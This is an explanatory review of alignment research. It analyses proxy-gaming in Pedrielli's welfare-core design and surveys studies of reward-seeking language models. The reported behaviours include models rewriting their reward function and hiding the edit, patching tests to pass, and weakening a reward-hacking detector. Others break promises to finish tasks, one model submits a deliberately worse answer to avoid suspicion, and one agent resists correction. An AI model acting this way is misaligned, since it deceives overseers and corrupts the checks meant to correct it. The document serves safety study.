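Here $w$ is a fixed-length list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training compares $C$ with $h$, an audited measure of human welfare on the same scale, and minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{id}} + \lambda_2\,(C - h)^2$$

To obtain $h$, at least three annotators rate each of the model's outputs, following instructions written in advance. So $h$ measures how good the annotators think an output is, not how anyone fares after reading it.

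Pedrielli lists four safeguards against wireheading:

- Developers compute $h$ independently of $C$.
- No gradients flow to $C$ during safety evaluations.
- Developers reserve 30% of the welfare channels for testing.
- Testers search systematically for cases where $C$ and $h$ come apart.

### What the welfare term teaches

Pedrielli's note doesn't work out what the welfare term does to the core, but the formulas are simple enough to calculate it. The gradient with respect to the core is

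$$\frac{\partial (C-h)^2}{\partial a^{(1)}} = 2\,(C-h)\,C(1-C)\,w$$

Suppose the core gives $C = 0.5$ and the annotators rate the reply 0.9. The gradient is 2 × (−0.4) × 0.25 × $w$ = −0.2$w$. Training moves the core against the gradient, so here it moves along $w$. If $w$ has length 1 and the learning rate is 1, one update from this term alone raises $C$ from 0.5 to about 0.55. The gradient is zero when $C$ reaches 0.9, after the core has moved about 2.2 units along $w$. If $C$ overshoots to 0.95, the gradient changes sign and the core moves back.

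The loss is therefore lowest when $C$ matches $h$, whether $h$ is high or low:

| Reply | Annotators' rating $h$ | Proxy $C$ | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the core matches the rating | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Helpful, but the core reads too low | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Helpful, and the core matches the rating | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

No gradient can pass through an annotator, so training treats the annotator's rating $h$ as a fixed number. The term trains the core to predict ratings but doesn't directly train the model to earn better ones. This falls well short of Pedrielli's stated aim of making human wellbeing "intrinsically valuable" to the system. Behaviour could still improve indirectly if a core that carries information about ratings also changes what the model writes, but the loss doesn't require that change.

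The identity term makes even prediction difficult. It rewards a core that stays the same, but ratings differ from reply to reply. If annotators rate half the replies 0.2 and half 0.9, a core that never changes does best by predicting the average, 0.55, every time.

### What freezing the proxy does

The weights $w$ and $b$ are learned, and Pedrielli freezes them during safety tests. Before they are frozen, the welfare term can push $C$ up simply by raising $b$. Freezing $w$ and $b$ from the start of training would stop the scorer from drifting this way.

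It would not stop the core from moving along $w$. In a simplified core of two numbers, the welfare proxy might read only the first and the rest of the model only the second. Raising the first number from 0 to 2.2 would then cut the welfare loss from 0.16 to zero without changing a word of any reply. A real network is unlikely to divide its core so neatly, but nothing in the loss prevents a partial split. Pedrielli's design normalises the core, which limits how far it can move, though this limit is loose. With a core of 16 numbers, the smallest size in the planned tests, and a $w$ of length 1, $C$ could still reach about 0.98.

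The identity loss slows this movement but doesn't prevent it. The loss squares the change at each step, so many small steps incur a much smaller total penalty than one large step. With the planned settings of $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.05$, and $\lambda_c$ set to 1, moving the core 2.2 units at once incurs a penalty of about 0.48. Spreading the same movement over 100 steps incurs about 0.005 in total, while closing the gap between $C$ and $h$ reduces the loss by 0.008 at every later step.

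Blocking gradients during evaluation doesn't help either, since an evaluation normally changes no parameters. If the core drifted along $w$ during training, that drift will still be present when the tests begin. Because the proxy is frozen, testers can at least compare scores from different tests.

Developers could instead place a stop-gradient between $C$ and the core during training. The welfare term would then adjust only $w$ and $b$. It could no longer push the core along $w$, but it also couldn't shape the core in any other way. The connection that is supposed to give the agent a concern for welfare also lets training satisfy the proxy easily.

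### When influencing the ratings would pay

Computing $h$ separately from $C$ doesn't make $h$ independent of the agent, because the annotators rate what the agent wrote. This does no harm as long as training treats each rating as a fixed target. If developers use the welfare term as a reward in reinforcement learning, the incentive to influence ratings returns, because training then strengthens any replies that bring $h$ closer to $C$.

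The agent's incentives depend on the value $C$ that its core happens to hold. In the invented wellbeing survey, helping led to a report of 0.6, flattery to 0.8 and altering the form to 1.0. If $C$ is 0.9, the penalty is 0.09 for helping and 0.01 for flattery or altering the form. If $C$ is 0.6, helping has no penalty and is the best choice. If $C$ is 0.2, the agent would do best by finding replies that people dislike.

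Using $h$ itself as the reward, or keeping whichever trained version gets the best average rating, would create a more direct incentive to raise $h$ by any available means. If developers used $C$ as the reward, the agent could increase its reward by shifting its own core, without influencing the raters.

Pedrielli accepts that Goodhart's law still applies: a measure becomes less reliable once a system is optimised for it. If $C$ is badly specified, improving it may not improve $h$. Pedrielli suggests testing $C$ on held-out and artificially generated cases, re-auditing it regularly with new annotators, and using several proxies with a penalty when they disagree. Several proxies would make it harder for the core to score better without improving its replies, since it would have to satisfy all of them at once. But proxies trained on the same ratings are likely to share some errors, so agreement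 among them wouldn't show that the replies had improved.

### Forge, anchor, preserve

Pedrielli (2025), in *RLHF might be aligning the wrong thing. A different approach*, adds a way to choose what the core should contain. Constitutional AI is an existing method in which a model criticises and revises its outputs using a written list of principles. Constitutional Identity Training applies the same procedure to the identity core:

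1. Given some context, the model produces a core vector.
2. Learned critics check the vector against rules such as "do not deceive".
3. If it breaks a rule, a revision step produces a vector that the critics judge more acceptable.
4. Training moves the model's core towards the revised vector, and leaves the core alone if it broke no rule.

These critics are not critics in the reinforcement-learning sense, because they classify identity states and don't forecast reward.

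This procedure is the "forge" stage. In the "anchor" stage, developers average the core vectors that the critics judged good and freeze the result. In the "preserve" stage, they continue training the model on new tasks with a penalty for moving the core away from the anchor. The penalty depends on the core's total distance from the anchor, so it penalizes slow drift in one direction as much as a single jump of the same size.

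The anchor is only as good as the critics, though, which are learned scorers. The forge stage pushes the core towards whatever they score highly. If a core can score well on the welfare proxy without changing the model's replies, it can score well with a critic in the same way, and the later stages would then preserve that core. Averaging adds another risk because the midpoint between two acceptable vectors may not be acceptable.

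Pedrielli claims only that keeping identity training, welfare signals and critics separate, and freezing some of them at the right time, should remove "some of the most obvious gradient directions" for gaming the proxy. This arrangement doesn't settle which constitution to use, escape Goodhart's law or make large-scale training safe.

Pedrielli says the full technical paper of December 2025 gives bounds on the core's stability, along with anti-wireheading results that assume causal separation and bounded domains, among other things. The stability analysis is Lyapunov-style, which typically means finding a quantity, such as distance from a resting point, and proving that it shrinks or stays small as the system runs. Such a bound can show that the core stays near its anchor, but not that the anchor represents concern for people or that the model acts on it. If causal separation means, as in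 the earlier note, that $h$ doesn't depend on $C$, the assumption also doesn't rule out an agent influencing the people who supply $h$.

Pedrielli acknowledges that the mechanisms that stabilise a benevolent identity could also stabilise a harmful one, or make a system harder to correct. In response, Pedrielli assumes a constitution with human-centred welfare constraints and calls for oversight and auditing that develop alongside the architecture. But developers are most likely to need to correct a system when they have chosen the wrong anchor without noticing. They can remove the preservation penalty from later training, but an agent that has learned to protect its identity might resist, like the agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid that walked around its user.

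### Keeping reward apart from value

The argument for separating a reward function from an ordinary critic is better developed. Both give high scores to good situations, but a reward function should score what is good in itself, while a critic also gives credit for what is likely to come next. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a slight mixture of the two can lead an agent to the worst possible behaviour.

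Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which is worth 0. When it tries to leave, it has a small chance $\epsilon$ per step of reaching a stepping stone, which is worth −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which is worth a large reward $M$ and returns it to the common state. The best policy always moves on, and earns on average

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

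per step. With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is about 0.97.

The stepping stone has a low reward but a high value, because the goal comes next. Suppose the designers' scoring function gives the stepping stone 5 points instead of −1. An agent that keeps moving collects about 1.03 points per step by this faulty score, and an agent that stays on the stepping stone collects 5. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest the environment allows. With these numbers, any score above about 0.99 for the stepping stone causes this failure. A reward function that is 98% true reward and 2% value scores the stepping stone just below that threshold, and a slightly larger share of value pushes the score above it.

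The failure needs a goal that is valuable but hard to revisit, and a stepping stone where the agent can remain. If $M$ is 20, $\epsilon$ is 1/15 and the stepping stone scores 1, moving on is still the best policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of mixing, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$ produce the failure.

An ordinary critic avoids this trap because training uses only changes in its forecast. With little discounting, an agent that stays where the forecast is high gains almost nothing from it. If designers put value into the reward itself, the agent collects it again at every step. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how designers can add bonuses for progress without changing which policies are best.

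Marklund and colleagues also explain how value gets into a learned reward function. People often choose between options by considering where each will lead, but common methods of reward learning assume that they consider only immediate rewards. If people compare single steps and choose by long-term value, such a method with unlimited data learns the value function, up to a constant, as the reward. In an earlier experiment with learned rewards, an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed indefinitely on the top rung, where the learned reward gave it points for being close to success.

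A hypothetical AI therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who often practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, and then for longer and longer. Its reward function, learned from choices between transcripts of professional therapy, may reward the one-minute exercise. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the therapist can score best by repeating the exercise forever. Wellbeing ratings could create a similar problem, because a person who reports feeling better may partly be reporting the hope of getting better.

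Keeping reward and critic in separate components wouldn't help this patient, because the human choices used to train the reward function already mix the two. Separate components prevent developers from accidentally adding value to the reward, but someone still has to work out which judgments concern ends and which concern means.

### Separate heads with strict priorities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies separation to the objective itself. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi starts from an agent with a single reward and an action called REWIRE, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. An agent that maximises reward will always choose REWIRE.

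Nayebi replaces the single reward with five "utility heads", each of which scores one thing: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum,

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \alpha_i U_i$$

with gaps between the weights large enough that doing better at the task can never make up for a safety violation. For example, let the weights be 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and let every head score between −1 and 1. If the agent waits for approval and everything else goes as badly as the proof allows, it scores 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. If it acts without approval and everything else goes perfectly, it scores −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. It is better off waiting.

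Pedrielli's loss also adds separate terms, but without such priorities. Since $C$ and $h$ both lie between 0 and 1, the welfare term contributes at most 0.05 at the planned setting. Any change that lowers the task loss by more than 0.05 therefore lowers the total loss, whatever it does to the welfare term.

Nayebi proves a limit on how often errors in learned heads can lead to violations of the priorities. In a one-step setting, the chance of a violation is at most the total error times a constant that depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, and a smallest penalty of 0.5 for an irreversible effect, the constant is 3.2, so a total error of 0.01 would allow violations in at most 3.2% of cases.

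That total includes the largest error in the learned objective over every possible history, although the paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error. The difference matters for proxy gaming because a head can be accurate on average and still have a few large errors, which an agent optimising the learned score tends to find and exploit.

The extension to many steps also assumes that each round's total stays within its designed range, which rules out an action like REWIRE if it can overwrite the weighted sum with something larger. The five heads are still combined into one number, and an agent that could change that number would have the same reason to do so as before. The necessary weight gaps are also possible only if the discount factor is below about one third, so that a reward three steps away counts for less than 4% of an immediate one. For more far-sighted agents, Nayebi proposes clipping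 the rewards.

If an assistant were trained on wellbeing ratings, the ratings would presumably go in the task head, which has the lowest priority. The assistant would then need approval before altering the survey form, which offers protection if the person approving understands the request. Flattery would be harder to stop, because the truthfulness head penalises false statements and an assistant can flatter someone with carefully selected true ones. Nayebi acknowledges that the design makes the risk of reward hacking depend on the quality of the heads. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments, but it suggests existing tools for each head, such as factual-accuracy tests for truthfulness.

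### The case against separation

Non-Dual Resonance Optimization, a proposal from another independent researcher, treats separation as the cause of the problem. On this account, separate gradient pathways for "self" and "world" allow a hidden objective to form, and an agent that models its sensors as external instruments can learn to silence them. The proposed remedy is a single shared encoder that processes signals from the agent's body and surroundings in one stream. Further penalties are meant to stop the agent from hiding information in a small part of the representation and to discourage the loss of sensory input.

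The two proposals concern different boundaries, so they disagree less directly than they seem to. Pedrielli separates the parts of a training system, while the rival proposal removes a division within the agent's model of itself and the world. A designer could in principle do both. The proposals conflict when a scorer takes its input from the shared encoder, because training the policy then changes what the scorer receives.

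The argument that a shared encoder prevents wireheading also has a gap. The penalty for losing sensory input depends on a measure of surprise, so an agent that silences a sensor is penalized, but one that replaces the sensor's signal with a predictable fake may not be. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent used its delusion box to do this. The proposal includes a prediction that covertly replacing a sensor would measurably increase surprise, but no experimental results.

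One of the planned tests is well chosen because it measures tampering directly. The agent can take an action that switches off part of its own training penalty, and the design fails if the agent uses that action in more than 5% of episodes. However, the author also maintains that the remaining design would still be structurally immune to wireheading if every prediction failed. An agent that kept switching off its own penalty would be strong evidence against that claim.

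### What Pedrielli's planned test would measure

Pedrielli's experiment compares three versions of a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The first, the baseline, gets ordinary task training. The second adds the identity loss, and the third also adds the welfare term, with ratings from an existing set of human preferences. The baseline gets the same number of extra trainable parameters as the other two, so any difference should come from the losses. Pedrielli estimates that the experiment needs one or two hours on a single graphics card.

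Pedrielli predicts that, compared with the baseline, the core will be about 10% more stable, accuracy will fall by no more than two percentage points under prompt attacks, and refusals of harmful requests will be about 15% more consistent after further training. If fewer than two of these three predictions hold, Pedrielli will consider the approach falsified.

None of these outcomes measures tampering or proxy gaming. The stability score is close to what the identity loss trains for, and a core that ignored its input and never changed would get a perfect score. More consistent refusals would be useful, but a system could produce them even if its welfare proxy no longer correlated with people's ratings.

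Neither Pedrielli's design nor its non-dual rival has results on large models yet. Pedrielli first described a small experiment on a fine-tuned open model, but has since described the completed test as synthetic and left language model experiments for future work.

With only modest additions, the planned experiment could provide some evidence about gaming. The researchers could track $C$ through training and have new annotators rate the model's replies at each stage, using the welfare channels held back for testing. If $C$ moved closer to the training ratings while the new ratings stayed flat, the core would be satisfying the proxy without improving the model's behaviour. To test for tampering, they would also have to give the model some way to influence the ratings and train it by a method that gives it credit for doing so.

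## Do language models trained by reinforcement come to seek reward?

Pedrielli's design is meant to stop an agent from gaming its welfare signal. How much protection developers need depends partly on whether their models seek reward. On the incentive view, a sufficiently capable model will pursue reward by any means that works. Turner argues that training strengthens whatever thinking led to reward before, which need not include a goal of getting reward. Researchers can now test these views on language models, which are trained on text about reinforcement learning and often write out their reasoning.

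### Three behaviours that look alike

Suppose a developer asks a model to write a function and scores it by running five tests. An automated process that scores a model's output, like the program that runs these tests, is called a grader.

The model might write code that just returns the five expected answers, which is proxy gaming because it exploits a flawed test. It might instead write a correct function but put single quotes around every piece of text because it expects the grader to prefer them. This is reward-seeking, because the model is acting for the grader's approval. Or it might rewrite the test file so that every test passes, which is reward tampering because it changes the scoring function.

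Evidence for one of these behaviours isn't evidence for the others. A model can learn to skip hard tests by rote, without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model may do honest work for years if its grader is accurate and it can't tamper with it. A model may even rewrite the test file out of habit, because doing so earned reward in the past. In the invented example of the wellbeing survey, neither flattery nor altering the form would show whether the assistant cared about its rating.

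### From flattery to the reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on mild gaming leads to reward tampering. They trained Anthropic language models on a series of tasks that rewarded progressively worse behaviour. A model first earned reward by agreeing with users' political views, then by flattering them about their work, and later by marking unfinished jobs as done on a checklist, even when told to leave the checklist alone. The final task gave the model access to a mock copy of its own training code, including the function that computed its reward. The researchers used this task only for testing, not for training.

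Models that had gone through the whole series rewrote the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In 7 of those trials, they also changed the testing code in a way that would hide the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Its true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, so the series probably made tampering at least 45 times as common. Retraining the models not to game the early tasks reduced tampering but did not eliminate it. Adding ordinary harmlessness training to the series did not prevent it either.

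This result fits the reinforcement view better. Practice at mild gaming carried over to a bolder act the model had never tried, an exception Turner's argument allows. A capable model that wanted reward above all else would have rewritten the function far more often than once in 730 chances. But these were 2024 models that may not have understood the opportunity, and the researchers designed the tasks to lead towards it. In some trials the model's private reasoning discussed raising the reward, so some reward-seeking may have spread along with the habit of gaming.

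### Cheating in real training tasks

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, replaced the staged series with coding tasks from Anthropic's training runs, choosing ones they knew were open to cheating. They told the model about possible cheats, either in the prompt or through extra training documents, and then trained it by reinforcement in the usual way.

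The model learned to cheat, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to everything, so that any comparison with the right answer succeeds. It also learned to patch the testing software to report every test as passed. Returning the object exploits a weak test, whereas the patch alters the reward process. The headline rates of reward hacking include both, so they don't separate gaming from tampering.

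The model then also misbehaved in ways that the coding tasks had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users in test scenarios and reasoned about hiding its goals. When the researchers asked it to help write a detector for reward hacking, it deliberately weakened the detector in 12% of attempts. Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

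The researchers added a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour in other settings fell by 75–90%.

The tasks and rewards were the same with and without the extra line, so reward alone cannot explain the spread. The model's original training text probably links cheating with untrustworthy characters, and permission breaks that link. This supports the reinforcement view, because what the model learned depended on how it understood its action as well as on the reward. The study is weaker evidence about reward-seeking. Weakening the detector earned the model no reward in the test, but a model that expected to cheat again might have wanted a worse detector.

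Permission to cheat might also hide reward-seeking instead of removing it. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, a set of forum comments, points out that inoculation prompting is supposed to make the model attribute its cheating to following instructions. Training might instead keep strengthening reward-seeking and tie it to features of the training environment. The model would then behave well in tests that lacked those features. According to Puria, researchers can't yet predict which will happen.

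### Setting the grader against the developer

These experiments don't make a model choose between its grader and the people it works for. Ordinary training seldom does either, because graders mostly reward what developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, created a conflict between the two by changing what a model believed about each. "Belief" here means information that the model acts on.

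The study defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition includes models that seek approval for its own sake and those that seek it only to protect another goal, for example by avoiding retraining. A model can also count as reward-seeking in coding tasks but not in conversation.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well as a test for reward-seeking, because capable models often recognise the test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it, so it gave the same answer as a model loyal to users would.

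The researchers therefore taught the beliefs by training the model further on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and style guides. In some of these, OpenAI's grader favoured list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership wanted ordinary loops. The researchers trained a second copy of the same model on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy saw about 9,200 documents. None of the documents described how AI models behave, because a copy could have imitated such a description without aiming to satisfy either the grader or the leadership.

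An earlier version of the method taught only one preference at a time, and it failed. In one case, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, so it used comprehensions. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences rules out this kind of inference.

The researchers then count how often each copy's answers have the feature in question, such as comprehensions. Let $q_1$ be the share in the copy whose grader likes the feature, and $q_2$ the share in the copy whose grader likes the alternative. The measure is the difference between the two shares in log-odds:

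$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{q_1}{1-q_1} - \ln\frac{q_2}{1-q_2}$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where there is little room to move. A rise from 90% to 99% counts for about six times as much as one from 50% to 60%.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the researchers think they hadn't trained this version enough to reverse the tendency.

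### What changed during the o3 run

The researchers then tested four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and the two directions of each conflict. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law about code.

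Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, late checkpoints favored the grader more than early ones did, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints had simply become better at learning from the documents, which should have affected those conflicts too. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two.

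Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so the researchers also set honesty against finishing a task. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then has to break the promise to complete its coding assignment. The table shows how often it did so, with log-odds gaps calculated from the rounded percentages:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Log-odds gap |
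|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little. The copy that learned that the grader rewarded honesty changed much more. It mostly kept its promise, even though the leadership in its documents wanted the task finished. A reward-seeking model can therefore be honest, but its honesty depends on the grader. The early and late checkpoints differed in the same way on a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble only by falsifying a regulatory report.

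In one transcript, which the researchers chose because it is especially clear, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, that the tests would fail if the model stopped honestly, and that it should make the promise and break it.

This is the strongest evidence for the incentive view's account of motives. A model that only repeated rewarded habits would not be expected to change its quotation marks after learning that a grader preferred the other kind. The late checkpoint used new information about its grader in choices as different as punctuation and honesty.

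The reinforcement view can still explain how the model came to do this. Because o3 had already been trained on text about graders, reinforcement could strengthen its reasoning about them, and Turner now accepts that this can happen in language models. But Turner also predicted that ordinary training wouldn't produce reward optimisation by itself, and the o3 result makes that prediction less likely to hold. The result still doesn't meet Turner's test, which requires a system to usually prefer a higher score to a finished task and to act on the reward signal itself, because the late checkpoint broke its promise in order to finish the task.

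The result also doesn't show that the model would tamper. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, some o3 checkpoints searched for and read the grader's files in up to a third of samples. Reading a grading script can help a model exploit it but doesn't change the reward process. A model that seeks approval has a reason to change that process, but the contrasting-beliefs tests didn't measure whether it would.

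### Does a habit of tampering become a wish for approval?

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement on coding tasks. Both had learned to rewrite the test files instead of solving the problems, so training had reinforced actual tampering. The researchers measured how far each model's use of comprehensions followed the grader, averaged over conflicts with the three other authorities:

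| Model | Gap before cheating was reinforced | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 percentage points | 86 percentage points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 percentage points | 15 percentage points |

The documents never mentioned rewriting test files, and choosing comprehensions doesn't help a model rewrite them, so training on one kind of cheating seems to have made the models attend more to graders in general. Tampering led to a wider concern with approval here, whereas in Denison and colleagues' experiment milder gaming led to tampering. Developers who find a model rewriting its tests therefore can't assume that fixing the test file will solve the whole problem.

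The effect was much smaller in Kimi K2.5. The documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company. Redwood Research had also independently judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly. The 2-point gap in the original Kimi model suggests that a capable model can finish training with almost no measurable preference for this grader's wishes.

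### Signs from other models, and a failed replication

Anthropic has looked for reasoning about graders that its models don't write down. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic steered the model away from its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So the representation was helping the model earn reward, which is hard to explain if all its success came from habits that didn't involve a grader.

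Written reasoning is a less reliable guide to whether a model seeks reward. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of a task's scenario, as when a tabletop player uses knowledge their character wouldn't have. Such reasoning also became more common during the o3 run. But in direct tests of reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions must have come without any written mention of the grader. The two checkpoints also differed by only a few percentage points, whereas the contrasting-beliefs method found a large difference between early and late checkpoints, so the size of any increase depends on the test.

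Other cases tell us more about models' ability to exploit weaknesses than about their motives. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. On METR's standard setup, it cheated at the highest rate of any public model the group had evaluated, but it could have had several reasons for doing so. An Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that wanted only the highest score on that task would have submitted the perfect answer, so Claude Mythos was at least partly trying not to get caught.

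The clearest null result comes from vigji, who tried the contrasting-beliefs method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement training. That training used verifiable rewards, meaning a program could check the answers, and did not make Olmo 3 more inclined to side with its grader.

There are two main possible explanations for this. Olmo 3's training may have lacked something that the o3 run had, such as scale or a certain mix of tasks, or the invented documents may not have changed the beliefs that Olmo 3 acts on. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model might only reflect a poor setup. They also found that models could recall the planted facts when asked but still fail to use them in complex tasks.

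The same sensitivity is a reason to be cautious about the positive result. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers didn't compare the original and altered models broadly enough to rule out side effects of the extra training. Differences in how convincing the documents were could also have favoured the grader, although this wouldn't explain why the grader's influence grew from one checkpoint to the next. The evidence therefore supports the claim that reinforcement *can* make a model seek reward, but not that it usually does.

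### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* proposes, based on a mathematical model, that the variety of tasks may partly determine whether a training run produces reward-seeking. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that offers a way to test such hypotheses by quantifying the training pressures behind a trait. They checked the framework on several models and training pipelines.

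A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how variety could favour reward-seeking when the amount of computing is fixed. Suppose a model shows some trait in a share $p$ of its attempts. In a simple model of reinforcement, like the one in Geodesic's simulations, each round of training changes that share by

$$\Delta p = \alpha\, p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

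where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and the two $\bar r$ terms are the average rewards of attempts with and without the trait. The trait spreads if attempts that show it earn more.

Now let the trait be reasoning about what the grader wants, and let the alternative be a separate method for each task. The model practises each approach $B$ times in total, spread evenly over $N$ tasks, so each approach gets $n = B/N$ attempts per task. Practice with a task-specific method helps only on that task. Suppose a fifth of the practice at reasoning about graders carries over from every other task. The rewards might then be

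$$\bar r_{\text{without}} = \frac{n}{n+50}, \qquad \bar r_{\text{with}} = \frac{m}{m+100}, \qquad m = n + 0.2\,(B-n)$$

The larger constant makes reasoning about graders slower to learn. With $B = 500$, the results are:

| Number of tasks | Attempts per task | Reward, task-specific method | Reward, reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.52 |

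With two tasks, the model gets enough practice to master each one directly, and it stops reasoning about the grader. Spreading the same number of attempts over fifty tasks leaves too little practice on each, so the model comes to rely on reasoning about the grader, which carries over between tasks. The size of that approach's lead depends on the computing budget. If the developer ran 25 times as many attempts, each of the fifty tasks would again get 250. Task-specific methods would then earn 0.83 and reasoning about the grader 0.96, so its lead would shrink from 0.35 to 0.13.

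On this account, the reinforcement view's mechanism can produce the kind of agent that the incentive view describes. Training only strengthens what has worked before, but when training is varied, that may be figuring out what the grader will reward.

The same reasoning applies to any motive that carries over between tasks, including trying to do what the user asked. Task variety alone doesn't favour serving the grader over serving the user as long as the two lead to the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues argue that developers can't get rid of reward-seekers just by adding more kinds of tasks, because a competent reward-seeker may score as well on them as an aligned model. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when the grader sometimes rewards something other than what the user wanted. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that reward-seeking motives will arise, partly because inoculation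 prompting can let a well-meaning model score nearly as highly as one that cares only about its training.

An experiment could separate the effect of task variety from the effect of faulty graders. Researchers could train copies of one model on few or many tasks, with accurate or faulty graders, using the same amount of compute for each copy. They could then give each copy contrasting beliefs about what its grader rewards and measure how far its behavior follows the grader.

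Some developers might prefer to filter out training text about graders, to remove the knowledge that makes reward-seeking possible. Puria would probably support removing details of particular training environments and tests, since a model would then be less likely to recognise them. Removing general knowledge of how training works is riskier. Models that follow an automated grader to the letter may still try to work out what people mean, because they can tell people and graders apart. A model that couldn't tell them apart might follow people's instructions just as literally.

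## Do rewards tied to an agent's own welfare resist tampering?

In those experiments, graders judged the models' work and rewarded them for it. An agent can also get reward from variables that represent its own needs, like the three in Metoyer's grid world. Such a reward can have a maximum, which gives some reason to hope that tampering with it won't benefit the agent.

### A reward with a ceiling

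The idea comes from work by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin in 2014, who defined reward as the reduction of a drive over bodily needs. They called this homeostatic reinforcement learning, after homeostasis, the way a body keeps quantities such as temperature near a set level. In Metoyer's version, each need $h_k$ changes at every step by

$$h_{k,t+1} = \text{clip}\big(h_{k,t} + g - s_k e_{k,t},\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

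Here $g$ is the growth rate, $e_{k,t}$ is 1 if the event that relieves the need has just happened and 0 otherwise, and $s_k$ is the amount of relief. The clip keeps the need between 0 and 1. The reward is again the drop in the drive $D$, which is the sum of the squared needs.

Suppose an agent's need to open doors is at 0.5. Opening a door resets the need to 0 and gives a reward of 0.25. The need then grows by 1/160 per step, so it takes 80 steps to return to 0.5. The negative rewards over those steps add up to −0.25, so opening a door again only makes up for what the agent has just lost.

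The same cancellation limits the total over a whole episode. Adding up the rewards for $T$ steps gives

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T$$

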